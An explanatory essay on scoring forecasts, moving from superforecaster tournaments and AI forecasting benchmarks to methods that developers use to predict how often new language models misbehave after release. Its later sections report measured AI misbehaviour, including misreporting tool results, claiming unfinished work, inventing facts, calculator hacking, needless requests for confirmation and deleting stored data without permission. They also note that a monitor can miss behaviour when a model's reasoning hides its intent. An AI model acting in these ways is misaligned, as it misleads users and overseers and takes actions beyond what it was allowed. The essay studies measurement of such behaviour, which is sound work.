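The Forecasting Research Institute says the algorithms did well because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, and others concerned quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that always predicts no change does well on the unlikely events for the same reason that forecaster A does, so the result is poor evidence that the participants' small probabilities were wrong. It does show that the participants had not demonstrated any skill beyond that of a simple rule.

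AI produced surprises in the other direction. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The other AI questions asked about scores on three tests:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
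| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some errors were overestimates of progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

If a no-change rule had given the olympiad gold medal a 0% chance, its Brier score on that question would have been 1, barely worse than the 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3%. Its log score, however, would have been infinite.

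### What the near-zero correlation shows

The organisers also hoped to learn whose estimates of long-run risk deserved more trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Given this result, neither people who think the risk from AI is tiny nor people who think it is large can cite this tournament as evidence that the most accurate forecasters agree with them.

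The lack of a strong correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates doesn't show that all the long-run estimates are equally good, or that short-run skill is useless over longer periods. Even a strong correlation would only have shown that accurate forecasters tended to hold a particular view, which could still have been wrong. The shortage of resolved questions also makes a real relationship hard to detect. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.15, which is about the largest that chance alone would commonly produce with 169 people.

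Experts were less surprised by AI progress than superforecasters were, but the overall accuracy scores also covered weapons and energy. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Questions that may never resolve

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to use the result, and nobody could score it at all if extinction happened. One substitute is to score forecasts of early indicators. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends clusters of short-run questions that are each strongly related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to one another, since ten questions about the same trend would add little information beyond the first.

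An early indicator can resolve clearly and still measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a survey in which 421 people forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigned to its models in 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, although three questions are too few to show much. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category. The indicators also depend on how a company labels its own products, which is not a direct measure of the harm they cause.

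Conditional questions connect an indicator to the outcome that matters. A forecaster might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% overall, 30% if a warning sign appears by 2030 and 16.7% if it does not. These forecasts are consistent if the forecaster gives the warning sign a 25% chance of appearing, because 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 16.7% ≈ 20%. In 2030 an evaluator can score the 25% forecast, but not the 30% or the 16.7%. The conditional forecasts show which estimate of the risk each forecaster has committed to holding once it is known whether the warning sign appeared.

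The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs. Such questions can help explain why people disagree, but a forecaster who predicts the warning signs well may still misjudge what follows from them. Most conditional questions with unlikely conditions will also go untested, because their conditions won't be met.

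#### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues propose randomly dividing highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and asking each to predict the other's median forecast. Organisers could then score a 25-year forecast within days.

The argument for this method is that if both teams study the question carefully and expect each other to do so, a forecaster's best guess about the other team's answer will be their best guess about the truth. The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

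That comparison also suggests the main objection to the method, that it rewards agreement. A forecaster who believes a risk is 5% but expects the other team to say 0.1% scores best by saying 0.1%. If reciprocal scoring had been the only test of the olympiad forecast in 2022, a superforecaster who privately gave AI a 30% chance of gold would have lost points for saying so. Forecasts near 2.3% would have looked accurate until July 2025.

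Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters could collude or settle on an easy guess, and want rules that make this impractical. Random assignment and separate teams help prevent deliberate coordination, but they can't remove a mistaken belief that both teams already share. Karger and colleagues recommend treating the scores with caution and trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict events that do resolve. They would also pair each long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that organisers can eventually compare the two results.

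This check will be weakest for rare catastrophes. Even if reciprocal scores agree well with ordinary scores on questions about next year's economy, they may not work for an event with no precedent.

### AI forecasters in 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy, so the data gave no good reason to think it differed from the superforecasters, though they do not prove that the two are equal. The report notes that the comparison relies on an extrapolation from forecasts made in 2024.

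Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about the old forecasts is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

ForecastBench also shows entrants the market price for market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that someone who submitted that price as their forecast would have an index of 70.9 in August 2026. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each have done significantly better if tested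 alone.

Metaculus compares its professional forecasters with bots more directly, because both answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to rule out luck. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer's individual ranking, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten.

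These results provide little evidence about rare events. In the spring tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, according to Metaculus. A forecaster who gave 1% on every one of those questions would have averaged a Baseline score of about −120. Metaculus reported results separately for yes-or-no, numerical and multiple-choice questions, but not for questions with low probabilities.

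The overall result could easily hide a serious error on such questions. Suppose the true risk is 1%, the professionals say 1% and the bots say 0.5%. The bots would lose an average of only 0.19 points per question for underestimating the risk by half, while the 95% confidence interval for the spring result extended 3.6 points in either direction.

Two analyses come closer to reporting scores for small risks separately. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) divides questions into easy, medium and hard according to how uncertain the AI systems' average forecast is. Dominus groups market questions by how far the price is from 50%. Both methods put a 2% chance in the same group as a 98% chance, and Dominus also averages over all forecasters, so neither shows which forecasters are good at judging small risks.

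### How the choice of questions changes a leaderboard

Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 questions, and lower scores are better. Both score 0.0099 on questions about rare events. On questions with uncertain answers, the first scores 0.20 and the second scores 0.15, so the second is better. But the first answers 80 rare-event questions and 20 uncertain ones, while the second answers 20 rare-event questions and 80 uncertain ones.

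| | Rare-event questions | Uncertain questions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80, scoring 0.0099 | 20, scoring 0.20 | 0.048 |
| Second forecaster | 20, scoring 0.0099 | 80, scoring 0.15 | 0.122 |

The weaker forecaster appears more than twice as accurate. Comparing entrants only on questions they both answered, or adjusting accurately for difficulty, would correct the ranking. Dominus describes simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute in which rankings by the adjusted Brier score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary score.

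Making everyone answer every question does not solve the problem for rare events, because a small share of uncertain questions can still decide the ranking. In a tournament with 950 questions like those in the 1,000-case example and 50 uncertain ones, C's warning sign would give it a total lead of 0.49 over B on the rare-event questions. If C's Brier score were worse than B's by 0.01 on each uncertain question, C would lose 0.50 on those questions and rank below B.

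The tournaments that made superforecasters famous left out very unlikely events, so superforecasters did not earn their reputation by distinguishing 1% from 0.1%. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. Good average calibration across many subjects may not hold for the subject a safety team cares about.

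Even the adjusted scores on ForecastBench depend on the mix of questions. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to harder questions being added to the pool, which raised the average difficulty in the formula. The typical entrant also did better relative to the market on questions where the market was uncertain. This could favour forecasters who answered more of these questions, but Dominus found that it hardly affected the superforecasters' result.

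Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination does not remove the effect of the mix of questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018) warn in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the usual splits suit repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain, and do not transfer easily to questions on many topics.

A tournament could instead publish a separate table for rare events. The organisers would have to select questions by a probability set in advance, such as a market price below 5%, because selecting them by outcome would reward alarmism. ForecastBench already records a market price ten days before forecasts are due. About half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and some entrants have answered more than 3,000 resolved market questions. Each of those entrants would therefore have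 answered about 1,500 questions with one very unlikely answer, and an evaluator could treat that answer as the event. If the questions were independent, 1,500 would be enough to detect a lead like C's over B with the log score, but not with the Brier score.

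## Scoring published forecasts of AI misbehaviour

A forecasting tournament may have to run for years to collect enough rare events, but a developer with millions of users can count misbehaviour within weeks of a release. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations. They published the forecasts and the outcomes, so readers can check the conclusions.

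### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In their method, deployment simulation, the researchers randomly sample conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then labels the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. If it flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model.

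Eleven of the 20 categories cover banned or harmful content, such as harassment. The other nine include inventing facts, misreporting what a software tool returned, and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes them comparable but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader overlooks half of all harassment in both sets of replies, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so it could miss the behaviour both before and after release if that reasoning concealed the model's intentions.

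### Ratios and likelihoods

Most of the study uses multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across its forecasts for three models.

This measure suits rare events because a twofold error counts the same at any base rate. But it treats underestimates and overestimates alike, although an underestimate is more likely to leave a safety team unprepared. It also isn't proper. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that a behaviour will occur in 1 of every 100,000 replies and a 10% chance that it will occur in 100 of every 100,000. The expected rate is 10.9 per 100,000, but the forecaster minimises the expected multiplicative error by stating 3.3 per 100,000.

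Williams and colleagues thought the ratio poorly suited to statistical tests, so for these they used the binomial negative log-likelihood. If K of N real replies show a behaviour and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N.

This is the log score of a forecaster who gives every reply the same probability p.

To avoid infinite penalties for forecasts of zero, the researchers add half an incident and half a quiet reply to the counts behind each forecast:

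smoothed rate = (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1).

Jeffreys smoothing adds 0.5 to both the number of replies with an incident and the number without, half as much as Laplace's rule adds. A simulation of 200,000 replies with no incidents gives a forecast of 0.25 incidents per 100,000 replies. The score stays proper because the researchers smooth their own counts before they submit the forecast, and the evaluator scores the submitted number unchanged.

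### The correlation of 0.91

The study's most impressive figure is a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates. It covers 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, one for each of the 20 categories in each of the three models. The researchers made the 40 forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, and only the 20 for GPT-5.4 without having seen the outcomes.

Pooling categories with different base rates can make forecasts look more skilful than they are. Per 100,000 real GPT-5.4 replies, the grader flagged invented facts in 322 and signs that the model thought it was being tested in only 2.2. Anyone who knows which behaviours are common will get a high correlation.

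The previous model's rates reflect this knowledge but contain no information about the new model. Williams and colleagues used them as a baseline but did not report how well the rates correlated with the outcomes. The figures below are calculated from the published rates, except for the simulation's largest error, which the study reports.

| | Simulation | Previous model's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Log-scale correlation, 20 categories for GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
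| Log-scale correlation, 27 forecasts of banned content for three models | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Median multiplicative error, GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average multiplicative error on a log scale, GPT-5.4 | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| The same average without calculator hacking | 1.53 | 1.75 |
| Largest multiplicative error, GPT-5.4 | 21 | 5.1 |

For GPT-5.4, repeating the old rates would have produced almost the same correlation as the simulation. Correlation also doesn't measure constant bias, so it would still have been 0.91 if every forecast had been ten times lower.

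Predicting the change in each rate from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is a harder test of the simulation. On a log scale, the correlation between predicted and actual changes is 0.39, or 0.73 excluding calculator hacking. Both figures, again calculated from the published rates, are probably too high, because chance errors in the measured GPT-5.2 rate shift the predicted and actual changes in the same direction.

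### Results for the largest changes

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

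Three of Challenging Prompts' six errors concerned extremism. No model had failed any of its extremism prompts, so the test set predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the other 14 cases, where rates changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

The simulation also did better relative to the baseline, the previous model's rates, when the researchers looked only at large changes. It was closer than the baseline to the outcome in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Looking only at large changes selects categories by their outcomes, which guarantees that the baseline is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of the 11.

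That selection would help even a forecaster who knew nothing about the categories. Someone who tossed a coin for each category to forecast either a 1.5-fold rise or a 1.5-fold fall would beat the old rate in about half of the 11 categories on average, and in at least 8 of them about 11% of the time.

OpenAI focuses on these categories because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change most. A safety team can see only which *forecasts* differ greatly from the old rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the published rates show that the simulation was more accurate than the old rate in four of them.

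### The test against the previous model's rates

Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered the prediction that the simulation would have a better average log-likelihood score than the previous model's rates. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The researchers used a sign-flip test to judge the role of luck. If neither method is better, each category's score difference was equally likely to favour either one. The researchers therefore tried all of the roughly one million combinations of signs for the 20 differences. About 66% favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that the simulation was better on average.

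Common behaviours dominate this average. For small rates, the penalty for being wrong by a given factor is proportional to the real rate, unlike under the Itakura–Saito loss. The penalty for forecasting half the real rate would be 87 times as large for invented facts as for self-harm. Harassment affected the comparison 55 times as much as self-harm did, partly because it was 17 times as common and partly because the two forecasts for harassment were further apart than those for self-harm.

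The table gives some of the contributions. The first three columns of numbers are rates per 100,000 replies, and the last is the simulation's score minus the baseline's, multiplied by 100,000. A positive difference means the old rates did better.

| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
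| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | +7.6 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | +0.1 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | −10.3 |
| Misreported tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| Total for all 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

Excluding invented facts would have given the simulation the better average, while excluding misreported tool results would have made it lose by much more. The result therefore depends heavily on a few behaviours, and 20 categories are too few to average out such large differences.

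The simulation still provided information that the old rates lacked. It predicted a threefold rise in misreported tool results almost exactly. Combining the two forecasts, as Murphy recommended for weather baselines, is one way to measure the value of that information. The published rates can be used to calculate each forecast's excess error, which is how much worse it scored than the real rates would have. On the same scale as the table, the excess error is 235 for the simulation, 171 for the old rates and 123 for a simple average of the two. Nobody registered the average in advance, so it needs testing on another model, but the result suggests that developers should use the simulation together with the old rates.

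### How the result changed between versions

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 between the first and second versions of the forecasts. The researchers registered the second version after making the simulation more realistic, a day before they looked at any outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the baselines. Negative differences in the table mean the simulation did better.

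| Version | Average difference from old rates | p | Average difference from Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | +4.8 | 0.64 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| 20 April 2026, before seeing outcomes | −7.8 | 0.20 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | +3.2 | 0.66 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

One error was in the GPT-5.2 rate for invented facts, which someone had copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Recalculating the score with each number shows that this mistake accounts for the whole change from −7.8 to +3.2. The other error had made the Challenging Prompts baseline too weak. Williams and colleagues disclosed both corrections, which worsened the simulation's results. They warn that the final p-value of 0.047 does not confirm their prediction about Challenging Prompts, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

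Challenging Prompts was a weak baseline even after the correction. To turn test results into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category to data from only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, this gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. Based on a calculation from the published scores, the old rates would have beaten Challenging Prompts by about 95% of the simulation's margin.

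### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues give two reasons why the old rates were hard to beat. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and the simulation had a constant bias that mattered most where little had changed.

To find the source of the bias, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its real replies. Since the model and conversations were the same, any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulated environment. They also isolated the effect of changes in what people asked by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users with those to its own users.

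Most of the largest errors came from simulating the environment imperfectly. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulated replies came from different software than the real ones, a mismatch they have since fixed. Chance is unlikely to explain the calculator-hacking error. The study included roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, and in that many replies the real rate would have produced about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to about three.

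The old conversations were also somewhat out of date. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, nearly six weeks before the GPT-5.4 sample began. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, so Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations. The same change might also improve the previous-rate baseline, so a fair test would apply it to both the forecast and the baseline.

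### What 700,000 conversations can reveal

Another registered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate. An automated audit of the real conversations found none. To set the rate, the researchers assumed that the audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and a 5% overall chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each.

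A behaviour expected to appear 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Twenty appearances in 700,000 conversations is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, which is the study's detection threshold. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000, but it assumes that an auditor would recognise a behaviour from a single case. There is little evidence that even ten cases are always enough. The only new behaviour available to test this was calculator hacking, which was relatively common. The audit would have caught it in GPT-5.1 before release.

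A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 7% chance of appearing in 700,000 of them. It would take 200 million conversations to expect 20 cases. Yet if users have a billion conversations with the model, the failure will happen about 100 times. More data would not help if the failure depends on a new feature that nobody used in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore see the method as an addition to tests that deliberately provoke failures.

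Importance sampling is one way to estimate the frequency of rarer failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to harmful replies. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample replies from it, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some query once in a million tries, and the unsafe version makes every harmful reply 100,000 times as likely. A sample of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful ones. Counting each as 1/100,000 of a reply gives the correct rate of one in a million. Sampling the original model directly would take about 3 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful reply. The estimate is less reliable if the original model gives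 some kinds of harmful reply that the unsafe version rarely gives. It also covers only one query, so a forecast for a whole release still requires knowing what users will ask.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues describe a method, developed at Anthropic, to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. A query that has produced only safe replies may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and estimate it from many replies or calculate it from the model's probabilities for a particular harmful text.

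The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in a test set and convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p). They fit a straight line between these converted values and the logarithm of the number of queries needed, on average, to find one with a probability at least that high. They then extend the line to the number of queries expected after release. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts such a line for many distributions.

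On such a line, every tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln p by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of a harmful reply and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Reducing it by a quarter twice more gives forecasts of 0.56% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 2.1% for the riskiest of 100,000.

The main experiments used 19 requests for dangerous technical information. For each request, a model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers used small samples of these to forecast the highest probability in larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried, 72% were.

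Some forecasts were much further off. The average error, taken on a log scale, was a factor of about 47. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 2,500 on the same scale.

A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the riskiest, did worse, with an average error equivalent to a factor of about 235. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the new one tends to overestimate. The share of underestimates is a poor score by itself, because someone who always forecast 100% would never underestimate, but the new method also had the smaller average error.

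The new method's advantage over the log-normal one was much larger when the researchers forecast how many queries would exceed a danger level that no test query had reached. The average error was a factor of about 6 for the new method and 4,500 for the log-normal one. The log-normal method got worse at this with larger test sets, probably because the many ordinary queries determined the shape of its curve.

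These results come from an easier setting than a real release. The test and "deployment" queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when they learn what works. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and checked their forecasts against more generated queries rather than real use. Williams and colleagues did check against real use, but their method cannot estimate the rate of a behaviour that never appears in the simulation.

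### Checking the forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has also published forecasts from its simulations in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, estimated that 56 of every 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy if no other safeguards were in place. It warned that some of its estimates had significant biases.

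Nobody has been able to score that forecast fairly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explained that the company had changed its simulation software so much that the real GPT-5.5 rates were no longer comparable with the forecasts. OpenAI said it would prioritise checking forecasts against real rates in future.

The new card's harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, is 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the earlier forecast for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new software, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from changes in the measurements or the conversations, not from better behaviour.

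OpenAI checked the new simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median multiplicative error was 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests the simulation's realism but not its forecasting ability, because the researchers already had the conversations that forecasters would have to anticipate.

One forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly checked against real use. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, the model performed seriously harmful actions, such as deleting stored data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of real work inside the company showed increases of similar size. However, some of the work replayed in the simulation came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast drew on data about how people used a nearly identical model.

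In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast a fall in serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags, which the percentage does not show. Seven flags against 15 and 70 against 150 would both be 53% reductions. If the models were equally prone to misbehave, a split at least as uneven as the first would happen by chance about 13% of the time, while one as uneven as the second would be very unlikely.

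Developers can make these forecasts easier to check by publishing the number of flagged replies and total replies in every category, along with the previous model's counts. They also need to keep the old grader and simulation software running until they have scored the forecasts. If they have to replace either, they can rerun the old forecasts with the new version before looking at the outcomes, as Williams and colleagues did in April.

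Outsiders can make their own forecasts from public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulations with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat simulations had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations using recent private conversations, and identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. In a companion post, OpenAI describes the WildChat predictions as surprisingly accurate. But outsiders still need the developer to report the outcomes, because only the developer can count how often the model misbehaves in private conversations.
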